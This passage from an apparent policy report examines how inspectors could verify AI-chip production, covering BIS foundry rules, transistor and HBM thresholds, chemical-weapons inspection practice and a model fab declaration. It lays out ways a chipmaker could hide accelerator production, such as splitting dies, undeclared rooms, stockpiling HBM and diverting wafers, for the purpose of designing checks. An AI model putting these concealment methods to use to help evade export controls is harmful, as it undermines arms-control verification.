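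In October 2023, BIS had already told foundries to treat as a warning sign any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have someone else add the memory.

These are general explanations, and neither BIS nor TSMC has published a full account of what TSMC checked in Sophgo's case. The order may not have looked strange, because Sophgo had a plausible reason to order a large die full of arithmetic circuits. It designed AI chips and other processors, and was affiliated with Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines.

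TSMC had made the original Ascend 910, so unlike most foundries it could in principle have compared new orders with that design. Comparing whole dies would probably have failed, because photographs described by Tom's Hardware show that the 910B has fewer processing cores than the 910 and differs from it in other significant ways. Software that searched new layouts for the 910's core might have done better, provided Huawei had not redesigned the core too.

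Once TechInsights had a die to compare, someone could connect it with a particular order. Inspectors could use the same method before shipment if they had reference images of known accelerators, but they would need another way to recognise a design no one had seen before. TSMC reported this case to the authorities, but inspectors might also face a fab that was helping its customer cheat and would not report it.

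### A presumption based on transistor count

BIS responded with the foundry due diligence rule, which took effect on 16 January 2025 and required compliance from 31 January. It covers logic chips made on a 16/14 nm or more advanced process, and any logic chip whose transistors are not flat. When a foundry or packaging company exports such a chip, BIS presumes that it is a controlled AI chip designed for data centres.

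The second part of the presumption matters because, as ArentFox Schiff explains, some powerful chips escape the licence requirement if they were not designed or marketed for data centres. A gaming chip can qualify, but under the new rule a customer's own description is no longer enough.

The 2025 rule gave exporters three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is on BIS's approved list, which began with 33 names including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek, or has a temporary "authorised" status.
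- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and attests that the transistor count is below the limit.
- A packaging company on another approved list, which began with 24 names, gives the same attestation.

The limit applies to everything in the finished package, and from 2027 it depends on whether the package contains HBM.

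| Date of export | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion transistors | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The explanatory part of the rule gives no separate figure for 2028. In every case the total has to be below the limit.

The rule estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. A foundry knows its process and can measure the die, so it can do this calculation without opening the design file. It only needs the packaging company to confirm what else is in the package.

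Suppose the density is 30 million transistors per square millimetre at 16 nm, 90 million at 7 nm and 200 million at 3 nm. The limit of 30 billion transistors corresponds to 1,000 mm², 333 mm² and 150 mm² of silicon, respectively. A single 16 nm die could not reach it, because a standard scanner exposes at most 858 mm² at once. A 107 mm² phone processor would have about 10 billion transistors at 7 nm but 21 billion at 3 nm. Ordinary chips therefore move closer to the limit as manufacturing improves, which may be why BIS planned to raise it for packages without HBM.

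An inspector could apply this test with a ruler and the name of the manufacturing process. But the test measures how much circuitry the package could contain, and a large server processor can exceed the limit as easily as an AI accelerator.

### Fewer exceptions from November 2026

The authorised status was temporary and covered designers that were based in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States and had no ultimate parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Their foundry has to report the chips and quantities sold to BIS every quarter and attach a form that helps identify suspicious customers. One question on the form is whether anyone seems to be paying too much.

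After 13 April 2026, a company was to keep this status for only 180 days after applying to join the approved list. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April date to 31 December 2026.

For much of this period, foundries had reason to wonder whether the rule still applied. BIS had issued it alongside the AI Diffusion Rule, a wider set of controls on AI chips, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the two as working in tandem. In May 2025 BIS announced it would not enforce the wider rule. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote to BIS that the announcement left unclear whether TSMC could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the new checks. He pointed out that such exports had supplied Huawei.

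In June 2026, two US senators asked the government to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to the Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the presumption for foundries and allowed fewer ways to overcome it. The change took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

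Attestations about transistor count no longer help designers if they or their ultimate parent companies are based in China, Russia or another country of concern. The same is true for designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. 이 reported that the shell companies BIS wanted to stop could divide an AI chip into parts, each below the limit, and order them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

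Only the designer's own approved or authorised status now counts for these companies, and the 2025 rule bars firms headquartered in China from joining the approved list. A small phone processor designed in China therefore faces the same presumption as a large accelerator if a foundry makes it at 16 nm or below. Within days, TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers, and the new rule threatened supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*).

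Closing the loophole this way creates a lot of work for BIS. The transistor limit had let most small chips through, and without it BIS has to review licences to separate harmless products from dangerous ones. A treaty that permitted phone processors and banned accelerators could not use such a broad presumption unless inspectors had a quick way to clear the permitted chips.

### How dense the memory has to be

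HBM is one of the more useful ways to tell the two kinds of chip apart. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's December 2024 control, an HBM stack needs a licence for China if its memory bandwidth density is more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This density is the amount of data the stack can move each second, divided by its area.

A stack that moves 460 gigabytes per second and covers 110 mm² would have a density of 460/110, or about 4.2, well above the threshold. An ordinary graphics memory chip might move 64 gigabytes per second in a package of 168 mm², which gives about 0.4. BIS set the threshold low enough to cover all the HBM then in production, which has a much higher density than other common kinds of memory.

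Dividing by area also prevents a manufacturer from evading the limit by selling two small stacks instead of one large one. If each small stack has half the bandwidth and half the area of the large one, its density is the same, so it is still over the limit.

The licence exception for packaging companies stops at a density of 3.3, so the stack in the example would not qualify. An inspector could measure a stack's area directly but would need a data sheet or an electrical test to find its bandwidth.

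### Signs from the reticle to the finished package

US rules also define AI chips by their computing performance. For some sales to China, for instance, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires the applicant to certify that the chips operate below set performance criteria. Nobody can measure this performance on a half-finished wafer, so an inspector at a fab or packaging plant would have to look for physical signs of what the chip will become.

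The table's rows follow the order of production, from the reticle store to the packaging line. The false positives and methods of concealment are mostly inferences from how these chips work, because nobody has published a trial in which inspectors tried to identify accelerators this way.

| Where | Sign | Other products with the same sign | How an owner could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reticle store | A die that fills most of the reticle | Server processors, graphics chips, network switches | Divide it into smaller dies and join them later |
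| Reticles and patterned wafers | Large repeated arrays of arithmetic units | Graphics chips, bitcoin-mining chips | Scatter the units among other circuits |
| Wafer sorting | Fewer than 100 dies per wafer | Any product with a very large die | Use smaller dies |
| Wafer sorting | Tests of matrix arithmetic and HBM connections | Data-centre graphics chips, scientific processors | Use general-purpose tests, or test elsewhere |
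| Interposer production | Spaces for several memory stacks beside a processor | Some server processors and network chips | Buy the part elsewhere, or connect the dies another way |
| Packaging plant's loading dock | Deliveries of HBM | The few other products that use HBM | Stockpile it beforehand, or design a chip without it |
| Packaging line | A processor and memory stacks in one package | Some server and scientific processors | Do the work at an undeclared plant |

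The signs near the top appear months earlier but are the easiest to confuse with something legal. HBM is a more specific sign, but inspectors who could enter only the fab would miss it.

### Die size and the number on a wafer

A reticle's pattern is four times as wide and as long as the image it prints, so an inspector could see the outline of a die without a microscope. An 814 mm² die, about the size of the largest accelerator dies, would fill almost the whole reticle. The same reticle could hold several copies of a 107 mm² phone processor.

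The difference is also visible on a finished wafer, where the dies form a grid. For a wafer of diameter d and dies of area S, a common approximation for the number of whole dies is

N = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S).

The first term is the area of the wafer divided by the area of a die. The second term allows for incomplete dies around the edge. On a 300 mm wafer, an 814 mm² die gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies. A 107 mm² die gives 660.6 − 64.4, or about 600.

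At an assumed yield of 60%, 1,000 diverted wafers would produce about 38,000 working accelerator dies. The wafers could move through the fab in only 40 lots.

The same 1,000 wafers would have produced far more phone processors. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield is e^(−DS), where D is the number of defects per unit area and S is the area of the die. A 60% yield at 814 mm² implies about 0.06 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, about 94% of the phone dies would work, giving roughly 560,000 working processors. The owner would have to explain about 15 missing phone processors for every accelerator die it gained.

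At wafer sorting, a machine touches electrical contacts on every die and records which dies work. An inspector watching the machine would see it test about 60 positions on an accelerator wafer and about 600 on a phone wafer, even if the operator had falsified the product name. Sorting is a particularly good place to check because every wafer normally goes through it and the inspector would not need to see the circuits in detail.

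But a count this low would show only that the die was large, and some server processors and graphics chips are nearly as big as accelerators. Such a count would be a serious discrepancy on a line declared to make only phone processors, but might not be one if server processors were also declared.

An owner could also avoid large dies. If a designer divided the 814 mm² processor into four equal parts, each would measure about 204 mm², and 300 would fit on a wafer. At the same defect density, 88% would work, enough for about 66 complete processors per wafer instead of 38. The connections between the parts would take up extra space and some packages would fail, but the owner might still get more working processors from each wafer.

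Chipmakers already divide large processors this way for ordinary commercial reasons, so inspectors could not treat small dies as evidence of cheating. At the illustrative 7 nm density used above, each part would count as 18 billion transistors, below the US limit of 30 billion, while the four together would count as 73 billion. BIS avoids this problem by counting the transistors in the finished package, but an inspector who saw only the wafer would not know how many dies someone planned to join.

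### Repeated arithmetic units and test programs

Most of an AI model's computing time goes to multiplying large grids of numbers. An accelerator therefore contains many copies of a circuit that multiplies and adds, arranged around blocks of memory. Photographs described by Tom's Hardware show 32 AI cores in four clusters on the original Ascend 910's processor die.

An experienced analyst can identify some of these parts by their shape and position. TechInsights' *Featured Report Analysis* describes a study of the Ascend 910's layout that picked out the HBM interfaces and the blocks that multiply matrices. The interfaces are especially helpful because designers normally put them along the edge of the die, close to the memory stacks. Even before any HBM arrived, they would show that the owner planned to attach it.

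Graphics chips make AI accelerators harder to identify because they also have large arrays of similar arithmetic units, and many contain matrix circuits for improving images in games. Bitcoin-mining chips consist almost entirely of repeated arithmetic circuits, though of a different kind. Server processors can have dozens of identical cores, but each usually has more varied circuitry around it.

A designer could disguise an array by mixing its units with unrelated circuits. This would lengthen the wires and probably make every chip slower and less efficient. The designer could also leave an HBM interface disconnected in the declared version and activate it in the prohibited one. An inspector comparing dies would then have to look for small differences in the wiring, or ask why a phone or server processor had the interface at all.

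The test programs used at sorting could confirm what the layout suggests. A program that checks matrix circuits at full speed, or sends signals through an HBM interface, is hard to explain on a phone processor. Many routine tests, however, can find a defect without showing what the circuit is for. They treat a chip as long chains of memory elements, send in a pattern of ones and zeros, and compare the output with the expected one. The owner could also leave the more specific tests until after packaging.

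### Interposers, memory and packaging

Many accelerators sit on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon whose dense wiring connects the processor to its memory. An 814 mm² processor with four 110 mm² memory stacks needs an interposer of at least 1,254 mm². A standard scanner cannot expose that much area at once, so the manufacturer has to join several exposures. Factories can make interposers on much older tools than the processor requires, so inspectors who visited only the most advanced fab might never see them.

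The contact points on an interposer also show where each die will go. Space for one large processor surrounded by four or more memory stacks would be strong evidence of an accelerator or a similar chip, such as a scientific processor. But an owner could buy the interposer abroad, or use small silicon bridges instead of one large sheet.

Tom's Hardware lists eight pieces of silicon in the original Ascend 910 package: one AI processor, one input/output die, four memory stacks and two dummy dies. The dummies do no computing and are there for uniformity. An inspector who counted all eight pieces as processors would greatly overestimate the package's computing power.

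HBM deliveries are easier to count. Each processor die needs four stacks, so the 38,000 dies from 1,000 diverted wafers would need about 152,000 stacks. Few companies make HBM, so inspectors could compare the suppliers' shipments with what arrived at packaging plants. If they tolerated a discrepancy of 1%, as the US exception for packaging companies does, about 1,500 stacks could go missing, enough for 380 processor dies.

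A stockpile of HBM would defeat this check until it ran out. Huawei had reportedly stored enough HBM for more than a year of production, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). Inspectors who began watching deliveries after that would have seen too little memory arriving to explain Huawei's output. They would first have needed to find and count what was already in storage, as nuclear inspectors do with uranium.

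An accelerator can also do without HBM. A designer can use cheaper graphics or phone memory, which moves data more slowly, or put a large amount of memory on the processor itself. Cerebras Systems, one of the approved American designers, puts the memory on a processor that takes up nearly a whole wafer. A check for HBM would not catch such a chip, but its size would make it obvious at wafer sorting. A design with several small dies and ordinary memory would be harder to spot, though its slower memory would make it less useful for training large models.

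The packaging line is the first place an inspector could see how many processor dies and memory stacks go into each product. Huawei did not need TSMC for this step, because TSMC could ship the dies unpackaged.

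## How chemical weapons inspectors check factories that can make many products

Many chemical factories can change products as easily as SMIC can switch between phone processors and AI accelerators, without moving any equipment, so their layout doesn't show what they make. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, 193 states have agreed to let inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) into such factories. The inspectors have almost three decades of experience with them.

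### One reactor, many chemicals

Makers of pesticides, dyes and medicines often use a multipurpose batch plant, which makes one product after another in the same equipment, whereas an ammonia works runs one process continuously in equipment built for it. The main equipment in a batch plant is the reactor, a stirred tank that may hold several thousand litres, with a jacket for heating and cooling. The operators pump in the raw materials in the recipe's order and hold the mixture at set temperatures for set times. They then send the result to other vessels to distil, filter or dry it. After a few weeks of one product, they wash everything out, reconnect some hoses and start on another.

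A reactor that makes a pesticide one month might be able to make an ingredient of a nerve agent the next. The recipe and the raw materials determine the product, much as recipes and reticles do in a fab.

Some equipment would still make an inspector curious, such as leak-proof pumps, unusually strong ventilation or linings that resist very corrosive chemicals. But makers of highly potent drugs need much of the same equipment to protect their staff, so it proves little by itself.

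### What states declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making any toxic chemical for use as a weapon. For inspections, it also lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers weapons such as sarin, and some of their ingredients, which have hardly any peaceful use. Schedule 2 includes chemicals with limited commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used in some inks and dyes and to make mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that is now used to make plastics.

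States must also declare many plants that make no listed chemicals, because those plants might be able to make them. These "other chemical production facilities", as the treaty calls them, include any site that made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in the previous year, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The threshold is only 30 tonnes for a plant making a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, since most nerve agents and mustard gas contain at least one of these elements.

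The site and inspection numbers below come from the OPCW's 2024 annual report (2025) and, for 2025, from its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The site numbers cover only sites that were large enough to qualify for inspection at the end of 2024.

| Type of site | Notice | Longest inspection | Sites open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Inspected in 2025 |
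|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 96 hours | 229 | 42 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | 24 hours | 374 | 10 | 10 |
| Other production | 120 hours | 24 hours | 4,441 | 137 | 130 |

Inspectors also visited 11 of the 28 Schedule 1 sites in each year, which brought both totals to 200.

A Schedule 2 declaration lists each chemical, the quantities and the plant's capacity, and states whether the plant is dedicated to that work or multipurpose. The declaration for an "other" site gives the site's main activities, the approximate number of plants and the total output in a broad range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, but doesn't name any products. An enrichment plant's questionnaire contains far more detail, including flow diagrams and layout drawings.

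According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, states report on the past year within 90 days of its end, and on planned Schedule 2 and 3 activities at least 60 days before the new year starts. If a Schedule 2 plant adds to its plans later, the state has to report this at least five days before the work begins. States don't have to report plans for the "other" sites.

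Under the treaty, whether a change matters depends mostly on the chemical and the quantity, not the equipment. The owner of an "other" site can therefore switch from a dye to a pesticide without telling anyone, as long as neither is on the treaty's lists. A treaty on AI chips would probably need a similar simplification.

### Choosing a site and visiting it

The OPCW selects Schedule 2 sites according to risk, based on their chemicals and the kind of plant. It selects sites in the other two groups by a random draw, weighted by geography and what it knows about each site. If inspectors have already visited a mixed site under one category, the OPCW counts it as previously inspected in the draw, so it should be selected less often.

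The treaty also limits how many Schedule 3 and "other" inspections one country can receive in a year. The limit is three plus 5% of the country's declared sites, up to 20. A country with 100 sites can get eight inspections, and a country with 1,000 can get 20, enough to cover 2% of its sites.

National officials escort the inspectors. In the United States, *15 C.F.R. Part 716* (2006) assigns this job to BIS, the bureau that writes the chip export rules. BIS has been responsible for escorting foreign inspectors through private factories for many years, and it is one of the agencies most likely to have a say in any inspection of American fabs.

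The visit starts with a briefing by the company, which should last no more than three hours, according to the guide from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. The company describes the site, its main activities, its safety rules and any limits on access. The inspectors then walk through the plant, ask questions and examine documents. At an "other" site, all of this must fit into 24 hours unless the two sides agree to an extension. In 2024 the average inspection took about eight inspector-days at an "other" site and 18 at a Schedule 2 site.

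Inspectors check whether the plant's reactors, feed lines, storage tanks and waste treatment suit the declared work. They also check that the plant is not making any Schedule 1 chemical. At Schedule 2 sites, they go through the records to see whether any of the listed chemical has gone missing.

Suppose a plant bought 120 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical during the year. If its batch logs account for 100 tonnes and its tanks hold 15, the company has to explain where the other 5 tonnes went. Inspectors could not find this gap from a drawing of the plant, and because a multipurpose plant can make many products with the same pipes, its layout reveals little about what it has made. They therefore rely more on records and the chemicals themselves than they would when inspecting the design of a cascade hall.

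Inspectors have less access to records at Schedule 3 and "other" sites, where they may see documents only if the host state agrees that this would help the inspection. A fab treaty with the same clause would let an owner withhold lot histories and reticle logs.

The OPCW can also compare records from different countries, because the exporting and importing states both declare large shipments of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. For 2023, states declared 807 transfers above the reporting threshold, and the two sides' figures disagreed in 567 of them, or 70%. Most of these mismatches are probably clerical, since states can classify a product or date a shipment differently. But because mismatches are so common, they give inspectors little help in finding a shipment that warrants concern. Anyone planning to match a mask maker's orders against a fab's records should expect many similar mismatches.

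### What a company may cover up

Chemical companies worried about trade secrets as much as the centrifuge owners had, so the treaty includes rules for limiting what inspectors see, known as managed access. The rules were written for challenge inspections, which one state requests at a site in another, but the host may also use them at sites the treaty classes as "other" production facilities.

The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. In exceptional cases, it may let only one member of the team into a room. If the host hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that what it hid is unrelated to a violation. For example, a company that covers a control panel might let inspectors see the raw materials going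 into the reactor.

The host may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains listed chemicals or the substances they break down into. Inspectors can bring a portable instrument that separates the sample into its components, breaks each component into fragments and weighs the fragments. Software compares the pattern of fragments with a library of known chemicals. In restricted mode, the software shows only matches with listed chemicals, so the inspectors don't learn the company's secret ingredients. The go/no-go test for enrichment works on the same principle, but this analysis has to cover many substances.

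### How often inspectors take samples

Inspectors seldom take samples, although samples are the most direct check on what a plant has made. Only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 involved sampling and analysis. From 2015 to 2024, 55 of 1,923 inspections did, or about 3%, with none in 2021 or 2022. At "other" sites, inspectors can send a sample to an outside laboratory only to settle an unresolved ambiguity, and only if the host state agrees, according to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

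Sampling can detect a chemical without explaining why it is there. In November 2018, samples from a government research centre at Barzah, Syria, revealed a Schedule 2 chemical. Syria was then under special measures that gave inspectors the right to enter every room at the centre. Inspectors returned six years later but still did not receive the technical information they needed to establish why the chemical was there.

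A test for listed chemicals can also miss an unlisted poison. In February 2026, five European governments announced their conclusion that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died of poisoning with epibatidine, a frog toxin that laboratories can synthesise. The OPCW's director-general replied that using any toxic chemical to kill someone counts as using a chemical weapon, so the ban still applied. But epibatidine is not in any schedule, so an inspector's instrument set to report only listed chemicals would not have reported it. A treaty that banned AI accelerators by listing known models would likewise miss unlisted ones.

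### Once in thirty years

At the 2024 rate, inspectors visit about 3% of the "other" sites a year, so a site would average 32 years between visits and have a 73% chance of going ten years without one. Inspectors visit each Schedule 2 site about every five years.

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, then about 80 in each of the first two pandemic years. It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, which India (2025) described as restoring the earlier level rather than an increase.

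In March the director-general warned that higher travel costs and worsening security might prevent the OPCW from completing even its 2026 plan. In November the agency was still missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full share. In *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, Deutsch (2026) reported for Reuters that the new director-general would pause operational activities in December.

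A flexible plant can also be clean on the day of the visit. Suppose the operator of an "other" site makes a forbidden chemical for two weeks and leaves no trace of it afterwards. At a 3% annual inspection rate, the chance that a randomly timed visit would fall within those two weeks is about one in 850. It is really lower still, because five days' notice may be enough to finish a batch and wash out the reactor. (A fab owner couldn't finish a wafer in five days, but could carry it out of the building.)

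How long evidence survives can matter as much as how often inspectors visit. Residue can stay in seals, filters and waste tanks, and purchase records last even longer. If the evidence lasted the rest of the year, inspectors would have close to a 3% chance of arriving while there was something to find. That is still low, but it is about 25 times as high with no extra visits.

Evidence can disappear outside factories too. In August 2025, Syrian weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the new Syrian authorities to keep them in place, but had to postpone its visit because the area was unsafe. When the team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said they had been removed on 24 December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The government, which was cooperating with the inspectors, promised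 to investigate.

The results of the factory visits don't establish how well the visits work. In 2024 inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's word for doubts about compliance that a visit leaves open. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Three times, an error in a declaration sent inspectors to a site that was not subject to inspection. The visits clearly improve the declarations, but inspectors could record no uncertainties either because every company complied or because a violator had five days to hide the evidence.

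Supporters reply that inspections don't need to catch every violation to discourage them. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* calls industry verification "a cornerstone of the Convention" and a basis for trust between states. The argument has some merit, because a company risks a great deal by making weapons on a site that inspectors may enter, and its workers might reveal it. A state could still make them at an undeclared site, a danger the treaty addresses through a separate kind of inspection.

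### Inspections nobody has asked for

Any member state that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection at any place in another member state, declared or not. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The host cannot refuse the inspection, though it can use managed access. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority.

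The host may then wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors enter the country before letting them inside the site's perimeter. With the 12 hours' notice, the total can reach five days, as long as the notice for an ordinary "other" site. But inspectors can secure the exits and check departing vehicles while they wait, which makes it harder to take equipment away.

The negotiators expected routine inspections to check the declared plants and the threat of a challenge inspection to deter cheating everywhere else. As far as public records show, no state has requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW still trains for one and reports to its member states on its readiness, most recently in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

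In the first years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it, and Iran denied this, but the United States never requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one may have to reveal intelligence and could face a request in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it. No state has made a request in nearly thirty years, so a state planning to cheat may reasonably doubt that anyone will.

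## A design declaration for a chip fab, tested against four ways of cheating

Proposals for AI treaties often assume inspectors could check chip production, but give little detail about what inspectors would do inside a fab. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. Seven include inspections of data centres, but only three include inspections of fabs.

### What the proposals leave open

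*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed drafts. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligent AI, and proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Factories could go on making AI chips, but a new technical body would track every chip from fabrication to installation in a monitored data centre. Tracking would cover high-bandwidth memory and logic dies, and also testing, packaging and assembly. A plant the body couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips.

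The draft leaves the monitoring methods and the definition of an AI chip to a future annex. According to its notes, current AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips because they have large memory and circuits for multiplying matrices, but a chip's function is difficult to judge from the outside. Both statements can be true, because the memory is attached to the processor only after the wafer has left the fab.

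Scher and colleagues also considered a ban on all new AI chips, but noted that it would still need some monitoring to confirm that fabs had closed or were making only other chips. A ban therefore doesn't remove the problem of a production line that can make both kinds.

The same institute has given fab inspection two different ratings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated it highly feasible with less than a year of preparation. Inspectors would use cameras, inventory audits and staff interviews to check that a fab had the capacity it claimed, built any agreed monitoring features into its chips, and produced nothing unauthorised. The report left the details of tracking chip production to future work. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated the readiness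 of fab inspection only "medium", meaning that it needs significant effort. The scales differ, and the earlier report assumes strong political support, but the lower rating seems fairer while the detailed methods have yet to be written.

Capacity is the easiest of these things to check. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. At the scanner speed given earlier, ten scanners can process at most 20,000 7 nm wafers a month. At 38 working dies per wafer, that is up to 760,000 accelerator dies a month, but none if the line makes only phone chips. To find out which chips the line makes, the paper suggests that inspectors examine a sample, possibly partway through production.

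Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, comes closest to covering design declarations. Baker lists design information verification as one way to find secret rooms at a fab, along with searches for undeclared machines, instruments on the production tools, and monitoring of purchases and exits. The list is meant to show what might be possible, not to recommend policy, and Baker doesn't specify what the owner would declare.

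In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA tools. The discussion covers three of them, none of which is design verification. The closest is the physical inventory listing, an itemised report of the nuclear material at a plant. Krawec's AI version is a confidential list of the hardware in a data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no authority exists that could demand it. A fab declaration would face the same obstacle.

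### A model declaration

The declaration below is inferred from nuclear, chemical and export-control practice. No treaty draft contains it, and nobody has tried it in a fab.

| Part | What the owner would state | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and connections | Floor plans, including the spaces below the floor and above the ceiling, with every door, bridge and tunnel | Layout drawings in the IAEA questionnaire |
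| Tools | The type, serial number, bay and installation date of each tool | The IAEA's list of essential equipment |
| Process flows | The order of steps and number of lithography passes for each product, without the recipes | Declared modes of operation at enrichment plants |
| Reticles | The product and layer for each reticle, with a reference image that stays at the fab under joint seal | The sealed photograph album in a cascade hall |
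| Wafer starts | The wafers started, finished and scrapped each month, by product | Batch records at chemical plants |
| Outlets | Every place where wafers can leave, and the plants that receive them | Declared withdrawal points for uranium |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, borrow the IAEA's distinction between whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. A baseline inspection of a fab would have to check both. Inspectors would scan the building, compare tool serial numbers with the makers' delivery records, and check a random sample of reticles and wafers. They would also search for undeclared rooms, tools and exits.

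After that, the owner would have to give notice of a short list of changes:

- a lithography scanner arrives, leaves or moves to another bay
- builders add an opening, rail or bridge that wafers could pass through
- the fab receives reticles for a new product
- wafers start going to a new destination

Two weeks' notice would be reasonable. MIRI's draft sets the same period for moving AI chips, and owners order reticles and scanners much further ahead. Adjusting a recipe or replacing a worn part wouldn't need notice.

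Inspectors would also make unannounced visits, no more than 30 days apart, because even a rushed lot spends about a month in the fab. On arrival they would watch the exits, copy the fab's list of lots, and choose which pods to open. The visit would be far less useful if the owner chose the pods or had a day to prepare them.

### The four tests

The estimates in this section use the same imaginary fab as before. It starts 20,000 wafers a month and takes 80 days to finish each one, so it holds about 2,100 lots at any time.

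| Way of cheating | Check most likely to reveal it | How soon | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tools in an undeclared room | Measuring the building, and comparing tools with delivery records | The next visit, probably before the tools make anything | A toolmaker that hides its sales, combined with a room inspectors can't enter |
| Tools or wafers shared with a neighbouring building | Outside views for a bridge, and seals or counters on doors for pods carried by hand | During construction for a bridge, or the same day for a pod | An exit that nobody watches |
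| Accelerator dies on a declared phone-chip line | Counting the dies on wafers from randomly chosen pods | Probably within 60 days | Small dies, or a false design registered at the start |
| Unfinished wafers sent elsewhere for packaging | Matching the wafers that leave with those that arrive | Perhaps a week after shipment | False scrap records, or an accomplice at the other plant |

### A room that isn't on the plan

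Chipmaking tools are hard to hide from inspectors who are allowed to measure the building. Suppose the outer walls enclose 20,000 m² on one floor, but the declared rooms, corridors and walls add up to only 19,400 m². Inspectors would have to find the other 600 m², which is enough space for several lithography scanners. Laser scans are easily accurate enough to reveal a gap this size. Inspectors should also return to rooms declared as offices or storerooms, because an owner could fill one with tools after the baseline inspection.

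With one extra scanner in the hidden room, and spare time on the declared tools for the other steps, the owner might process up to 2,000 more wafers a month without building a complete second production line. But the scanner would need power, cooling and filtered air, and the owner would have to move wafers to it. Inspectors could look for ducts, cables and rails that lead to a place the plan shows as empty.

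Serial numbers add a second check, if inspectors can trust them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a similar check for data centres, in which inspectors receive the layout in advance and compare the chips' serial numbers with official records. It also describes how people could fake such an inspection, citing the 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro on charges of conspiring to smuggle chips to China.

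Although a working scanner is much harder to fake than a chip, its nameplate is not, so inspectors would want the toolmaker's own delivery records. Those records are most useful when the toolmaker has no reason to help the fab. They would give inspectors less assurance about a Chinese fab that buys Chinese tools or an American fab that buys American ones.

A declaration for one fab also can't reveal a secret fab somewhere else. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. They expect this barrier to become less reliable if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, although hidden data centres would become difficult to find before hidden fabs did.

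### The building next door

A wafer bridge is easy to see, and the US government already treats a bridge to an advanced fab as a warning sign, under Red Flag 27. A fab declaration could go further and require the owner to declare all the chip plants on the site together, even those owned by other companies.

Pods that staff carry across a yard are much harder to catch. Suppose an advanced fab next door makes 1,000 prohibited wafers a month, or 40 lots, and staff bring each lot into the declared building ten times to use its tools. That is 400 visits a month, or about 13 a day. If each visit lasts six hours, the building would hold three or four prohibited lots at a time. Inspectors who opened 50 of its 2,100 pods at random would have less than an 8% chance of finding one.

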